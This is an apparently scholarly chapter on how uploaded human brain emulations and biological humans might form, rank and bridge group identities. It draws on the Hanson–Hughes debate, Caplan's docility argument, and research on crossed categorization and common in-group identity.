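Wages would be the hardest thing to win. In Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, an email exchange, the bioethicist James Hughes wants the kinds of rules that labor movements have won before, such as collective bargaining and limits on working hours, plus a rule that emulations must spend at least 30 percent of their computing time on themselves. Hanson replies with a hypothetical case. Suppose it costs $1 a year to run an emulation, the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year, and an emulation called John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. If he obeys the law, they will cost him $1 million a year. If he instead makes 10,000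 copies of himself and hides the computers, they will cost $10,000 a year plus the expense of hiding them, and his copies presumably won't report him.

Enforcing the wage would require inspecting every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, and Hanson added that a single country without the rule would undermine it. Hughes agreed that global governance would be necessary. Hanson guessed that regulation could raise emulations' wages to at most about ten times the unregulated level, which might be around $1 a year.

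Social competition would be difficult when the worker undercutting an emulation's wage is another emulation. Emulations could agree that they deserved more, and each could still prefer to be the one hired. Strikes would have the same weakness, because an employer could replace the strikers with copies of a worker who hadn't joined them, or restart the strikers from versions saved a month earlier, before they were angry. Unless emulations controlled their own saved files, they could hardly bargain over pay.

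Votes might be easier to win, because a legislature could grant them without changing the value of an hour's work. Hughes suggested two chambers, one for personalities and one for bodies, so that a large copy family would have one voice in the first and many in the second. He offered this tentatively and said he found the whole prospect troubling.

Emulations who competed for any of these things could also lose existing goodwill. Tajfel and Turner note that white people in the American South had stereotyped enslaved people as "childlike", but quickly adopted openly hostile stereotypes once the people they had enslaved threatened their position. Biological humans who had been fond of emulations might likewise turn against them once they began making demands.

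### Whether emulations would be low-status at all

Hughes criticized Hanson for showing too little interest in redistribution from rich to poor. Hanson answered that in a world of emulations it wouldn't be obvious who the poor were. People could be human or emulated, rich or poor, and copied seldom or often, which makes eight classes, and who was poor would depend on how people were counted.

| What people count | Who comes out poorer |
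|---|---|
| Each individual's income | Emulations, especially the most-copied ones |
| The number of copies in a family | Emulations with few copies |
| Income compared with the cost of staying alive | Many biological humans |

If an emulation cost $1 a year to run and earned $2, it would have twice what it needed to live, while a biological human on $10,000 a year might barely get by. Hanson pointed out that taxing emulations to support biological humans would take from the poor and give to the rich if one compared individual incomes. But the same tax might take from the comfortable and give to the needy if one compared what people could afford. Hughes at first said that a transfer from rich to poor would be enough, whoever they were. He later granted that it was a serious problem whether to treat a family of copies as one very rich person or a vast number of very poor ones.

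The same ambiguity applies to status. An emulation angry about her wages would count each copy as a separate individual, while a biological human afraid of losing his pension would count each copy family as one unit. Each would have figures showing that the other side was better off, and each could feel wronged. Two groups that both think they have lost out may be harder to reconcile than two groups that agree on which one is dominant.

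Emulations might also rank high on ability and low on nearly everything else. In 1994, Hanson argued mainly that uploads would cost less than human workers, not that they would be more capable. Later, in a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted on Econlib, he described biological humans as less able and expected their share of total wealth to shrink. A group that did most of the work and thought itself cleverer, but owned little and could not vote, would find it hard to accept its position as fair.

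The first emulations could have high status. Hanson expects them to come from high-income volunteers at the peak of their careers, so they might be celebrities, closer in status to astronauts than to servants.

If emulations had higher status, biological humans would be the ones choosing whether to leave, redefine their group or compete. They could leave by uploading. The theory suggests that this would weaken biological humans as a group, because the ambitious would go and the rest would find it harder to organize. Those who stayed might also get less sympathy. Hanson leaned toward the view that people who refused to convert would have a weaker claim to help. Hughes accepted that argument for people who chose a disadvantage, but he worried about treating everyone who stayed biological as undeserving.

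Emulations and biological humans would not see the ranking as equally stable. Caplan calculated that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 percent chance of taking biological humans' property, the chance over one calendar year would be about 40 percent, assuming roughly a hundred generations a year. Fast emulations would also judge how long the ranking had lasted by their own sense of time, and they could take its age as proof either that it was permanent or that its end was overdue.

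### Why the disadvantaged might defend the ranking

Some psychologists doubt that low-status people usually want change. In 1994, John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed what became system justification theory, which holds that people need to see their society as fair and natural. This need can outweigh people's interest in their own group, so poor people may defend an economy that keeps them poor. If Jost and Banaji are right, many emulations would come to believe that biological humans deserve to be in charge.

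Tajfel and Turner already knew of similar evidence from decades of research, in which members of subordinate groups, including Black Americans and Maoris, rated their own group unfavorably and the dominant group favorably. They argued that people accept a ranking when it is so firmly established that they can't picture another. They also pointed out that the pattern had begun to reverse in several of these groups within about a decade, often while their material conditions were improving. A general need to defend the system can't easily explain such quick changes unless something else can suddenly overcome that need.

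Jost and his colleagues predicted that the most disadvantaged people would sometimes defend a system most strongly, since they have the greatest need to make sense of it. In 2013, Mark Brandt tested this with survey data from 65 countries and found no consistent tendency for low-status people to see their societies as more legitimate.

Other critics accept that disadvantaged people sometimes support hierarchy but think they do so for their group's sake. Carvalho, Pinto and colleagues, in *Support for Group-Based Inequality Among Members of Low-Status Groups*, assigned 113 people to arbitrary high- or low-status groups and led all of them to think the ranking was unstable. They expected low-status members who were more eager to compete to support inequality more, because people who think they may soon be on top have a reason to protect the top position. They report results in line with this.

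An emulation who said that hierarchy was natural could be resigned to serving biological humans or looking forward to ruling them. A survey might not distinguish the two, but asking whether she thought the ranking would ever change would help.

### Caplan's docile emulations

If Caplan is right that emulations would be "robot-like", they would not resist. He expects owners to copy humble workaholics with little personal life. Creators' *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?* reports that he made the same point in a public debate with Hanson in New York.

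Caplan argues that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Biological humans would initially decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, and self-interest would lead them toward slavery. Employers usually have a selfish reason to treat workers well, because they don't know how much a worker could do under pressure. Copying would remove that reason. An owner could make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and punish every later copy that did less. Caplan sees little reason to fear organized rebellion, because people would breed emulations for docility, as they do farm animals. He doesn't think emulations would be conscious, so this prospect doesn't trouble him.

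If Hanson is right about selection, the research in this section is a poor guide to how emulations would behave, because it describes ordinary people. Nobody has repeated Reicher and Haslam's prison study with men an employer picked because they never complained. Hughes saw the same possibility and disliked it. He wrote to Hanson that competition for low wages would weed out the emulations who wanted unions or a minimum wage.

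In *Caplan on Age of Em*, one of several blog posts answering Caplan, Hanson says that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine and physical jobs. He thinks the best model for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and that nobody gets good work out of them by torture. Caplan's counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb while fearing execution if they failed. Hanson allows that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than today's workers, who he notes already put up with more open ranking than foragers would have.

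Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* looks for evidence that slave owners valued docility. Slave price records from the American South show that buyers paid more for artisan skills and for a guarantee that a person would not run away, but Hanson found nothing on docility itself. Psychologists group docility with passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. But the guarantee against running away seems to support Caplan, since owners who paid for it evidently wanted people who would not resist.

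Hanson wrote the review quickly, and the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) objected in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some of its statements were wrong. He questioned, for example, a passage stating that slaves were usually a minority and made up about 10 percent of the population in the American South. In the 1860 census, they were about a third of the population of the slave states.

Hanson's best argument, in *Caplan Debate Status*, is that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either have volunteered, expecting decent treatment, or been killed. Volunteers with successful careers would be unlikely to agree to become slaves. But he concedes that if slavery were ever legal, an owner would need only one productive emulation, because copies of it could fill every slave job.

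Caplan says docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them, but his method for measuring their ability depends on frightening them. The threats would give all the copies the same grievance against the same owner, whom they couldn't leave, and the emulations selected for those trials would need to be docile enough to bear it. Monitoring would also be difficult. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's steps, pointed out that an owner who checked on typical emulations once a day would see them only once every three or four years of their time.

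Even if owners could select perfectly for docility, they would be selecting for obedience to themselves. A docile emulation would help put biological workers out of their jobs, or work against its owner's biological rivals, if its owner told it to. It would probably also serve a thief who stole its file.

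## Memberships that cut across the line between emulations and humans

A hospital, a parish or a football club could include both emulations and biological humans. Social scientists call such memberships cross-cutting, because they join people on opposite sides of another divide. An emulation who resented biological humans as a class might still work with some of them, pray with others and support the same football club.

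Hanson relied on this idea in 1994 when he considered whether emulations would seize power. He wrote that short people could in principle agree to kill all the tall people tonight, but they have reason not to, because some of their best friends are tall and they know that the blond people might be next. The fear of being next doesn't require friendships across the divide, only that everyone belong to several groups, any of which could become a target. He therefore expected revolts mainly from segregated groups, and thought the best way to keep the peace was to let emulations live, work, lend and trade with everyone else.

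### Why a shared membership should weaken a divide

Anthropologists described the effect before psychologists tested it. Brown (2011), in *Prejudice*, retells Max Gluckman's account of the Nuer of Sudan, who may not marry any relative closer than seven generations. They have to marry outside their own community, so any village is likely to contain in-laws from the neighboring ones. A man who joins a feud against the next village may be attacking his wife's brothers. The Nuer also limit the weapons they use in fights between their own tribes, but not in fights with foreigners. Gluckman thought that cross-cutting ties could increase aggression toward people who shared none of them.

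The psychologist Willem Doise explained the effect through ordinary habits of perception. Sorting people into groups, like labeling Tajfel and Wilkes's lines, exaggerates the differences between groups and hides the differences within them. If an emulated nurse is thinking about both occupation and kind of mind, a biological nurse will seem more different from her because one is emulated and the other isn't, and more similar because they share a job. The two distortions should roughly cancel. If every nurse were emulated and every patient biological, the distortions would reinforce each other. Miller gives a simpler reason in a grant summary: a person whose memberships all put her on the same side has no competing loyalties to restrain her.

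### The laboratory record

In one of two experiments reported in Deschamps and Doise's *Crossed category memberships in intergroup relations* (1978), teenage girls rated groups of people on stereotyped traits. Half rated simple categories, such as "males" or "adults", and the others rated combinations, such as "male adults". The girls who rated combinations saw smaller differences between the sexes and between age groups.

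In the other experiment, boys and girls played games around a rectangular table, with the boys on two sides and the girls on the other two. When the children were asked how well everyone had done, each sex thought it had done better. With a different set of children, the experimenter first gave red pens to the boys on one side and the girls on the next side, gave blue pens to the rest, and casually remarked that there was now a group of Reds and a group of Blues. These children showed no bias between boys and girls. They even rated those who differed from them in both sex and pen color as highly as those who matched them in both.

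That last result has not held up. Brown and John Turner found that people were more biased than usual against those who shared neither of two artificial categories with them, and later experiments replicated this. Researchers disagree about how much bias remains against people who share one category. Brown and Turner found some, while Vanbeselaere later found almost none. Crisp and Farr (2004), in *Moderation of Intergroup Memory Bias via Crossed Categorization*, suggest that out-group memberships weigh more than shared ones because people pay more attention to negative information, which would mean that people who share neither category face the most bias.

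Reviews of the literature have not settled how crossed memberships affect bias. Urban and Miller's 1998 meta-analysis found that, overall, the effects of the memberships added up, with signs that one category could dominate the other. In the same year, Migdal, Hewstone and Mullen compared 11 explanations and found most support for Doise's. Mullen et al. (2001), in *Crossed categorization versus simple categorization and intergroup evaluations*, concluded that crossing two categories can raise or lower bias, depending on how researchers define bias.

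An invented example shows how the definition can matter so much. A Catholic emulation rates strangers from 0 to 10. She starts at 5, adds a point for each membership she shares with the stranger and subtracts a point for each she doesn't. If she thinks only about kind of mind, she gives emulations 6 and biological humans 4, a gap of 2. If she thinks about religion too, she gives these ratings:

| Stranger | Rating |
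|---|---|
| Emulated Catholic | 7 |
| Emulated non-Catholic | 5 |
| Biological Catholic | 5 |
| Biological non-Catholic | 3 |

The gap between an emulated non-Catholic and a biological Catholic is now 0, so there is no bias between them. The gap between an emulated Catholic and a biological non-Catholic has doubled to 4, while the gap between emulated and biological Catholics is still 2. If memberships add up like this, religion would help biological Catholics at the expense of biological non-Catholics. In *40 Years of Multiple Social Categorization*, Prati, Crisp and Rubini quote Mullen's team as concluding that crossing memberships can "redirect" bias but "does not eliminate" it by any definition.

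Crisp and Farr tested whether thinking about one shared membership might soften the original divide in general. They told 42 female undergraduates that they were good at estimating numbers of red shapes, and told some that they were also good with circular shapes. Each student then wrote about the people on the other side, who were good with blue shapes. Some wrote about them in general, others about those who shared their skill with circles, and the rest about those who were good with four-sided shapes instead. Finally, all the students read personality profiles of one "red" and one "blue" person and tried to remember the traits.

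Crisp and Farr counted the traits students remembered that favored their own side, meaning good traits of the red person and bad traits of the blue one. Students who had written about blue-shape people in general remembered 1.87 of these on average, compared with 1.50 for those who had written about a shared skill and 2.42 for those who had written about a second difference. The decrease with a shared skill was statistically significant, but the increase with a second difference was only a trend. The differences were less than one trait, and the study had only a few dozen students. Still, the profiles didn't mention circles or squares, so the shared membership seems to have changed how the students thought about the red and blue groups themselves.

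Weakening the boundary between emulations and humans may not make them treat each other better. *The crossed categorization hypothesis* describes two experiments, one that crossed race with gender and one that crossed relationship status with the size of a person's hometown. In both, people sorted others into groups less strongly when the categories crossed, but they were no less biased.

### When one membership outweighs the rest

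Outside the laboratory, people rarely care equally about two memberships. Brown describes a study in which Cantonese children in Hong Kong said how much they would like children of either sex from four ethnic groups. Sex mattered most, and the children liked Cantonese children of the opposite sex no better than Indian children of their own sex. Among Muslims and Hindus in Bangladesh, religion mattered most. People rated those who shared their religion favorably and others much lower, regardless of nationality or language.

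Being an emulation could outweigh other memberships, and then an emulated Catholic would see a biological Catholic as a biological human first. Grigoryan (2019), in *Crossed categorization outside the lab*, points out that crossed-category designs can measure how much each real membership counts. Researchers could already ask people to rate imaginary emulations and biological humans of various faiths and jobs, and see which detail affected the ratings most. That would show how biological humans might rank the memberships, but not how emulations would.

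Shared memberships may also fail to change an accepted ranking of groups. In a Canadian survey that Brown helped to run, academics recommended pay for imaginary applicants for a research job. They recommended about $1.60 less per interview for French-speaking men than for equally qualified English-speaking men, and French-speaking and English-speaking academics made similar recommendations. Emulations and biological humans could likewise sit on the same hiring committee and agree to pay emulations less.

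### How people combine their own memberships

The experiments above mostly concern how people see others, but people also differ in how they combine their own groups. Sonia Roccas and Marilynn Brewer called this social identity complexity in 2002. An Italian Catholic with a simple identity thinks of Italians and Catholics as roughly the same people, so her "us" contains only Italian Catholics. If she has a complex identity, she knows that the groups overlap only partly and counts all Italians and all Catholics as "us".

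Prati and colleagues report that people with more complex identities tend to be more tolerant of outsiders. Among Muslim immigrants in the Netherlands, those who saw less overlap between their ethnic group and their other groups distanced themselves less from the Dutch and favored their own group less. These are correlations, so tolerant people may find it easier to notice that their groups differ.

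Helena would begin her life as software with an identity as complex as the original Helena's. A simple identity could then become simpler. If every surgeon and every Catholic she dealt with was an emulation, she might come to think of "surgeon", "Catholic" and "emulation" as names for the same people. A complex identity would be hard to keep up unless she met people who shared only one of her groups.

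Thinking about many memberships at once may reduce bias in a separate way. People can handle about four categories at a time, according to Prati and colleagues, and experiments that described a stranger by five have found less bias, apparently because participants stopped relying on categories and judged the stranger as an individual. But people may treat that individual as an exception. An emulation could become fond of one retired Welsh biological schoolteacher who loves chess and still think badly of biological humans in general.

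### Cross-cutting ties and civil war

In a 2012 study of more than 100 countries, Joshua Gubler and Joel Selway found that civil war was on average nearly twelve times less likely to begin where class, region and religion cut across ethnicity. They argue that rebel leaders in such countries find it harder to recruit, because fewer people share the group's nationalist goals, leaders have less social control over members, and members communicate less with one another.

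The twelvefold difference is a correlation. Countries that were already peaceful may give people more chance to mix, and wars can drive groups into separate regions and jobs. *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict* (Selway, 2017) reviews more than 50 quantitative studies of inequality between groups. All the cross-national studies of how civil wars begin linked them to this inequality. Findings about riots were inconsistent, even within a single country, and some evidence suggested that making groups more equal can worsen conflict. Early emulations would be too few to fight a civil war, so the findings about civil war, the most reliable ones, apply least to them.

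The account of recruitment may also apply poorly to emulations. They could send messages to one another faster than any human movement could, and a leader who recruited her own copies would know how they thought. So cross-cutting ties would have to work mainly through divided loyalties.

Some other studies that Selway reviews are relevant to the wealth gap that Hanson expects. One found that ethnic groups much richer or much poorer than the national average were more likely to be involved in civil war than groups near the average. Biological humans, as the richer group, might therefore start a conflict as easily as emulations. Gubler and Selway also found that economic inequality between ethnic groups was more dangerous when the groups lived in separate regions and followed different religions. Poor emulations who clustered around remote data centers and had their own religion would fit that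 description closely.

A few wealthy emulations would weaken the link between wealth and kind of mind, but they could also pay for a movement that emulated workers could not afford. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray have argued that war takes both money and fighters, so a group with rich and poor members can supply both.

### Measuring how far a membership crosses

The index that Selway developed gives a group division a score from 0, when it coincides exactly with another, to 1, when the two are unrelated. It is 1 minus a statistic called Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two ways of sorting people go together. MRC CBU's *Cramer's V* gives the formula:

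V = √(χ² / (N × min(r − 1, c − 1)))

Here N is the number of people, r and c are the numbers of rows and columns in the table that sorts them, and χ² (chi-square) measures how far the actual counts are from those expected if the two divisions were unrelated.

Suppose there are 100 biological humans and 100 emulations, and that 90 of the humans and 10 of the emulations own capital, such as company shares. Half of the 200 people are owners, so if ownership were unrelated to kind of mind, each group would have 50 owners and 50 non-owners. Each of the four actual counts differs from 50 by 40, so each adds 40²/50 = 32 to χ², for a total of 128. With two rows and two columns, the last term of the formula is 1, so V is √(128/200) = 0.8 and cross-cuttingness is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

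If instead half of each group belongs to the same religion, the actual counts match the expected ones, so V is 0 and cross-cuttingness is 1. The table gives scores for these and some other invented cases.

| Membership | Biological members (of 100) | Emulated members (of 100) | V | Cross-cuttingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of capital | 90 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Owners, after 30 more emulations receive shares | 90 | 40 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
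| Church that condemns scanning | 50 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Church equally common in both groups | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Chess club with two members | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Emulations at a high speed | 0 | 50 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| One copy family | 0 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

Cross-cuttingness might affect how differently people rate the two groups. Suppose an emulated worker who owns nothing rates people by kind of mind and by ownership, as in the earlier example. With a cross-cuttingness of 0.2, she would give the 100 emulations an average of 6.8 and the 100 biological humans 3.2, a gap of 3.6. If ownership were equally common in both groups, the gap would be 2.

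The index gives the chess club a perfect score although the club connects only two people, and it would give a church the same score even if the church's emulated and biological members never met. Copying emulations would distort the index. If emulations multiplied to 10,000 and 10 percent of them still owned capital, cross-cuttingness would rise from 0.2 to about 0.74, even though a biological human would still be nine times as likely as an emulation to own capital.

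### Hanson's eight classes

Hanson forecasts that some of the eight classes formed by the three distinctions in his debate with Hughes will be common and others rare or empty. If the distinctions were unrelated, all eight classes would be common and each distinction would cut across the others.

| Kind | Individual wealth | Copies | Who would be in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Rich | Few | Most biological humans, living on investments |
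| Biological | Poor | Few | People who lost their wages and owned little else |
| Biological | Rich | Many | Nobody, as long as scanning destroys the brain |
| Biological | Poor | Many | Nobody, for the same reason |
| Emulated | Rich | Few | Investors who uploaded and refused to be copied |
| Emulated | Poor | Few | Workers whom few employers wanted |
| Emulated | Rich | Many | Copies who kept a large share of what they earned |
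| Emulated | Poor | Many | Most of the workforce |

In Hanson's 1994 essay, firms lend emulations the money for their computers, and biological humans own shares in those firms. If loan payments take enough of emulations' wages, most biological humans can stop working and still get richer. The line between owners and workers, and between creditors and debtors, would then nearly match the line between biological humans and emulations. One reason not to treat this as settled is that Hanson says, in Hanson and Hughes, that he made no prediction about how unequal wealth would be within either group.

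Two of the smaller classes could connect emulations and biological humans. An investor who uploaded to live longer and never let anyone copy her would want borrowers to repay their loans, just as biological shareholders would. Poor biological humans and emulated workers would have less in common than their shared poverty suggests, because the obvious way to help the poor humans is to tax the emulated workers.

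Siroky and Hechter, in *Ethnicity, class, and civil war*, treat ethnicity and class as separate sources of solidarity and ask why some countries have ethnic conflicts and others class conflicts. If many emulations owned capital, disputes over wages and taxes could divide people by class, with emulations and biological humans on both sides. If hardly any did, every such dispute would also be between emulations and biological humans. Paying emulated workers partly in shares is therefore among the more direct ways to weaken the division between the two groups. In the table, giving shares to 30 of the 100 emulations more than doubles the cross-cuttingness of ownership.

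### Memberships that could join the two sides

Firms would probably be the best early source of ties between emulations and biological humans. Hanson expects that at first most of an emulation's co-workers would be biological and most physical work would be set up for human speeds. These ties would weaken as biological humans went from co-workers to shareholders, because shareholders and workers rarely meet and have opposite interests in wages. Training might produce even fewer ties. Selway suggests that a group shut out of universities loses the chance to connect with the elites of other groups. Emulations copied with their skills already in place would never have biological classmates, even if no law kept them out.

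Emulations and biological humans in the same city would share a stake in its power supply, flood defenses and local taxes. But an emulation could leave over a communication line in minutes, so she might care less about the city's future than a biological resident with a house there.

A religion could have emulated and biological members in every country, and a shared faith might matter even to believers who seldom met. But a congregation where emulated and biological members met at the same speed would do more to weaken the divide between them than two congregations that met at different speeds and shared only a creed.

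Shared nationality could unite more emulations and humans than any other membership, provided that emulations kept their citizenship and still felt attached to their country. It could also do the most harm, because if one country welcomed emulations and the others expelled them, nationality would coincide with the division between emulations and humans, and the two sides would have separate governments and armies.

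### Memberships that only divide emulations

The high-speed group and the copy family in the table have no biological members, yet both get respectable scores because the formula also counts the people outside a group as having something in common. Sometimes they do, as slow emulations and biological humans share a pace of life. But people don't feel close to each other just because they all lack memories of Helena's childhood, so a copy family separates its members from other emulations without tying any of them to biological humans. The exception would be a family whose original was still alive. If scanning no longer destroyed the brain, a biological Helena could go on operating in Recife while her copies worked elsewhere, and all of them would remember the same mother.

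Divisions of this kind could still protect biological humans by preventing emulations from acting as one bloc. *The minimal group paradigm* offers slight support for this, since its three-group experiment found no significant favoritism. Hanson's point about blond people also applies, because a small copy family that helped larger ones rob biological humans would have to worry that it could be robbed next. A small family could have this fear without any affection for biological humans, but a family of a billion copies might not have it.

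The same divisions could make biological humans seem more foreign. Suppose a fast emulation from Helena's family rates strangers on the earlier scale by kind of mind, speed and family. She gives a fast emulation from another family 6, because they share two of the three, and a biological human 2, because they share none. The gap of 4 is twice what it would be if she considered only kind of mind.

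Emulations would probably also have ties across their own divisions, such as work teams drawn from many copy families. Those ties might keep the peace among emulations, as marriage does among the Nuer. But the Nuer never applied their limits on weapons to foreigners. Similarly, biological humans would benefit from the emulations' ties only if they belonged to some of the same teams.

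## Keeping emulations inside a shared human identity

Belonging to the same parish or hospital would unite only some emulations with some biological humans, but a shared human identity could include all of them if both sides agreed that emulations were part of humanity. Social psychologists have spent decades studying how to get members of two groups to see themselves as one, and their experiments show how this might work or go wrong for emulations.

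### Redrawing the boundary

In their common in-group identity model, the psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio accept that people favor their own group and try to change whom people count as members, a process they call recategorization. If Helena's neighbors thought of themselves as biological humans, their favoritism would work against her emulation, but it would help her if they thought of themselves as human and counted her as human too. Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues describe two ways to bring this about in *Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior*: reminding people of a membership they already share, such as a nation, or giving them a common goal or fate.

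The reasoning draws on Marilynn Brewer's earlier conclusion that favoritism usually means thinking better of insiders, not worse of outsiders. When people form a group, they feel closer to its members and about the same toward everyone else. So people who stop thinking in groups and treat everyone as an individual should feel less close to former insiders, while people who start to see both groups as one larger group should feel closer to former outsiders.

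Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, tested this with 360 students at the University of Delaware. In each session, two groups of three sat in separate rooms and imagined that their plane had crashed in northern Minnesota in January. Each group chose a name for itself and ranked ten salvaged items, such as a gun and a can of shortening, by their value for survival. The researchers then brought the six people together in one of three ways:

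- As one group, they sat in alternating seats, chose a new joint name and agreed on a single ranking. They could qualify for a $10 lottery by beating another group of six.
- As two groups, they sat on opposite sides of the table, kept their names and competed with each other to qualify.
- As separate individuals, they sat at six tables with their backs to the center of the room, used nicknames and competed alone.

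Afterward, the students rated one another from 1 to 7 on how likable, honest, cooperative and valuable they had been, and said whom they would elect as leader in a real crash.

| How the six people met | Rating of original group | Rating of other group | Gap | Leader votes for original group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As two groups | 5.80 | 5.31 | 0.49 | 53% |
| As one group | 5.71 | 5.54 | 0.17 | 37% |
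| As separate individuals | 5.39 | 5.12 | 0.27 | 54% |

The last column leaves out students who voted for themselves. Two of the five other candidates came from each student's original group, so an unbiased group would score 40 percent. The gap in ratings was smaller in both the one-group and separate-individuals conditions than in the two-groups condition, and the difference between 0.17 and 0.27 was not statistically reliable. But the gap shrank in the one-group condition because students thought better of the newcomers, and in the separate-individuals condition because they thought less of everyone, especially their original partners, whom they still preferred as leaders. If this applies to emulations, telling people to judge each mind on its merits, whatever it runs on, would leave them thinking less of one another than telling them that they are all human would.

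The three conditions differed in several ways. Only the students who met as one group cooperated with all the others, and only they knew they had won when they rated the others. Gaertner and colleagues reply that a good mood from winning should also have raised ratings of original partners, which didn't happen. In an earlier experiment, Gaertner and Dovidio changed only the seating, and students in alternating seats felt more like one group and were less biased in their leadership votes. This answers much of the objection that these other differences reduced the bias. But these groups had existed for about an hour at most, and 28 percent of the students in the one-group condition still didn't choose "one group" as the best description of how it had felt.

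Recategorization can also change whom people help. In an experiment that Dovidio and colleagues describe, people heard a student explain that illness had kept her from finishing a project, and could offer to put up posters for her. Those who thought in terms of two groups offered to put up an average of 4.83 posters for a member of their own group and 2.25 for a member of the other. When the researchers had led people to see everyone as one group, they offered 3.08 and 3.92, respectively. The average was about 3.5 in both conditions, so people spread their help more evenly but didn't offer more of it. If emulations began to think of all humans as "us", they might help other emulations less, and those emulations might resent it.

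### Holding two identities at once

People with a dual identity hold both a smaller identity and a larger shared one, as many people do who think of themselves as both Black and American. In *Subgroup Relations*, Hornsey and Hogg (2000) compared this with stressing only the shared identity. They emphasized the university, the field of study, both or neither to 178 university students in the humanities or in math and science, then had them make decisions. Bias was lowest when they emphasized both identities and highest when they emphasized only the university. They saw the same pattern in another experiment with 135 students.

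A shared identity can increase bias because people value what makes their group distinct and defend it when a larger group seems about to absorb it. In *Superordinate and Subgroup Identification as Predictors of Intergroup Evaluation*, Stone and Crisp (2007) gave 85 British students a paragraph arguing that the British should give up any claim to special status and call themselves simply European. Students who identified more strongly as British then showed a stronger preference for British teammates and leaders over French ones, while those who identified more strongly as European showed a weaker preference. In later experiments, European identification was associated with less bias only when the researchers had reminded participants of Europe, but British identification was associated with more bias with or without the reminder. A shared human identity might likewise need constant reminders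 to reduce bias, while loyalty to other emulations might increase bias without any.

Hornsey and Hogg also found that people were more sensitive to descriptions of a larger group when their subgroup lay wholly inside that group than when it extended beyond it. Emulations would lie wholly inside humanity, if they counted as human, but would extend beyond any single country. An emulation might therefore care more about how people described humanity than about how they described a country such as Brazil.

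Majorities tend to prefer a single common identity, while minorities tend to prefer a dual one, according to Dovidio and colleagues. This matters because the majority's reaction can do harm. In one study, white students at Colgate University watched a video of a likable Black student, who ended by saying how he saw himself. They could then volunteer time to help a Black student organization.

| How the Black student saw himself | Viewers' average prejudice score | Hours volunteered |
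|---|---|---|
| A Colgate student | 1.68 | 0.85 |
| A unique individual | 2.32 | 0.55 |
| A Black Colgate student | 2.47 | 0.30 |
| A Black person | 2.24 | 0.25 |

Mentioning the university he shared with viewers helped a student very little if he also mentioned his race. In a follow-up, he asked for help with his own project, and viewers offered to put up 2.73 posters on average if he had called himself a Colgate student, but about half a poster if he had called himself a Black Colgate student.

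These preferences vary by place. In Portugal, a single common identity reduced bias more among Black children, while a dual identity reduced it more among white children. Dovidio and colleagues mention the suggestion that many of the Black children were from recent immigrant families and wanted to be accepted as Portuguese, while the white children wanted to keep some distinction. The first emulations might resemble those Black children more than the Colgate student, because they would be newcomers who wanted acceptance.

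### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Before a football game in Delaware, interviewers wearing one of the two universities' hats asked fans to answer questions about food. Among white fans, 59 percent agreed when a Black interviewer wore the hat of the fan's university, compared with 36 percent when the interviewer wore the rival's. The hat made no significant difference when the interviewer was white. So a visible sign of shared membership may help most when the person wearing it would otherwise seem like an outsider.

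Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante (2020), in *Building Nations through Shared Experiences*, used a much larger natural experiment. National football teams happened to play important matches while a survey of African countries was under way, so the economists could compare people interviewed in the 15 days before a match with those interviewed in the 15 days after. After other researchers found errors in the data, Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante (2024) published revised results in *Correction to “Building Nations through Shared Experiences”*. In the revised results, people interviewed after a win were 29 percent less likely to put their ethnic group before their nation, a fall of about four percentage points, and 30 percent more likely to trust other ethnic groups, a rise of 14 points.

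Countries that barely qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations had about 8 percent less civil conflict over the next 25 weeks than countries that barely missed out. The estimate was similar for the first 12 weeks and the next 13, but less certain for the later weeks. Wins in friendly matches had no detectable effect on identity, and wins against rivals had a larger effect, so a shared experience probably has to matter to people to affect identity. With the corrected data, Campante and colleagues could no longer clearly distinguish wins from draws.

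In 2024, Jan Voelkel and colleagues published a test of 25 short treatments on about 32,000 Americans to see which reduced hostility between Democrats and Republicans. The most effective ones showed sympathetic people from the other side or stressed identities that both sides shared. The largest reductions were about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Part of the improvement remained about two weeks later.

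An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 41 years in 15 days. If the national joy lasted 15 days of felt time, the emulation would lose it in about 22 minutes of clock time. The match would seem to last two months. Shared celebrations could work on emulations running near human speed, but most of the emulations in Hanson's economy would hardly notice them.

The field studies are also limited because researchers reminded people of a membership that was not in doubt. The Africans were citizens of one country, the football fans attended one of two universities, and Democrats know that Republicans are American. Emulations would first need biological humans to agree that emulations are human.

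### Identification with all humanity

People differ in how strongly they feel part of humanity. In 2012, Sam McFarland, Matthew Webb and Derek Brown published a scale that measures this by asking people how close they feel to their community, their compatriots and people all over the world, and how much they care about each. High scorers were more concerned about human rights and humanitarian need, knew more about them, valued the lives of compatriots and foreigners more equally, and were more willing to give to international relief. These links remained after the researchers controlled for ethnocentrism and similar attitudes. Members of Human Rights Watch also scored higher than other people.

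A faithful emulation would presumably start with the original person's score for identification with humanity. Companies could therefore test people before scanning them, and favoring high scorers might do more for biological humans than any later campaign to promote a shared identity. But the evidence is correlational, and a person who feels close to people all over the world has only ever had biological humans in mind. After uploading, she might feel close to both kinds, or she might come to care mainly about the people she lived among.

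### Who serves as the model of a human

Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel raised a serious problem for the common identity approach in 1999. People compare groups by the standards of a larger category that includes both, as when Catholics and Protestants compare themselves as Christians (Waldzus, Mummendey and Wenzel 2005). Mummendey and Wenzel proposed that each group tends to treat its own traits as typical of the larger category, a tendency they call in-group projection. The other group then looks like a poor example of the category.

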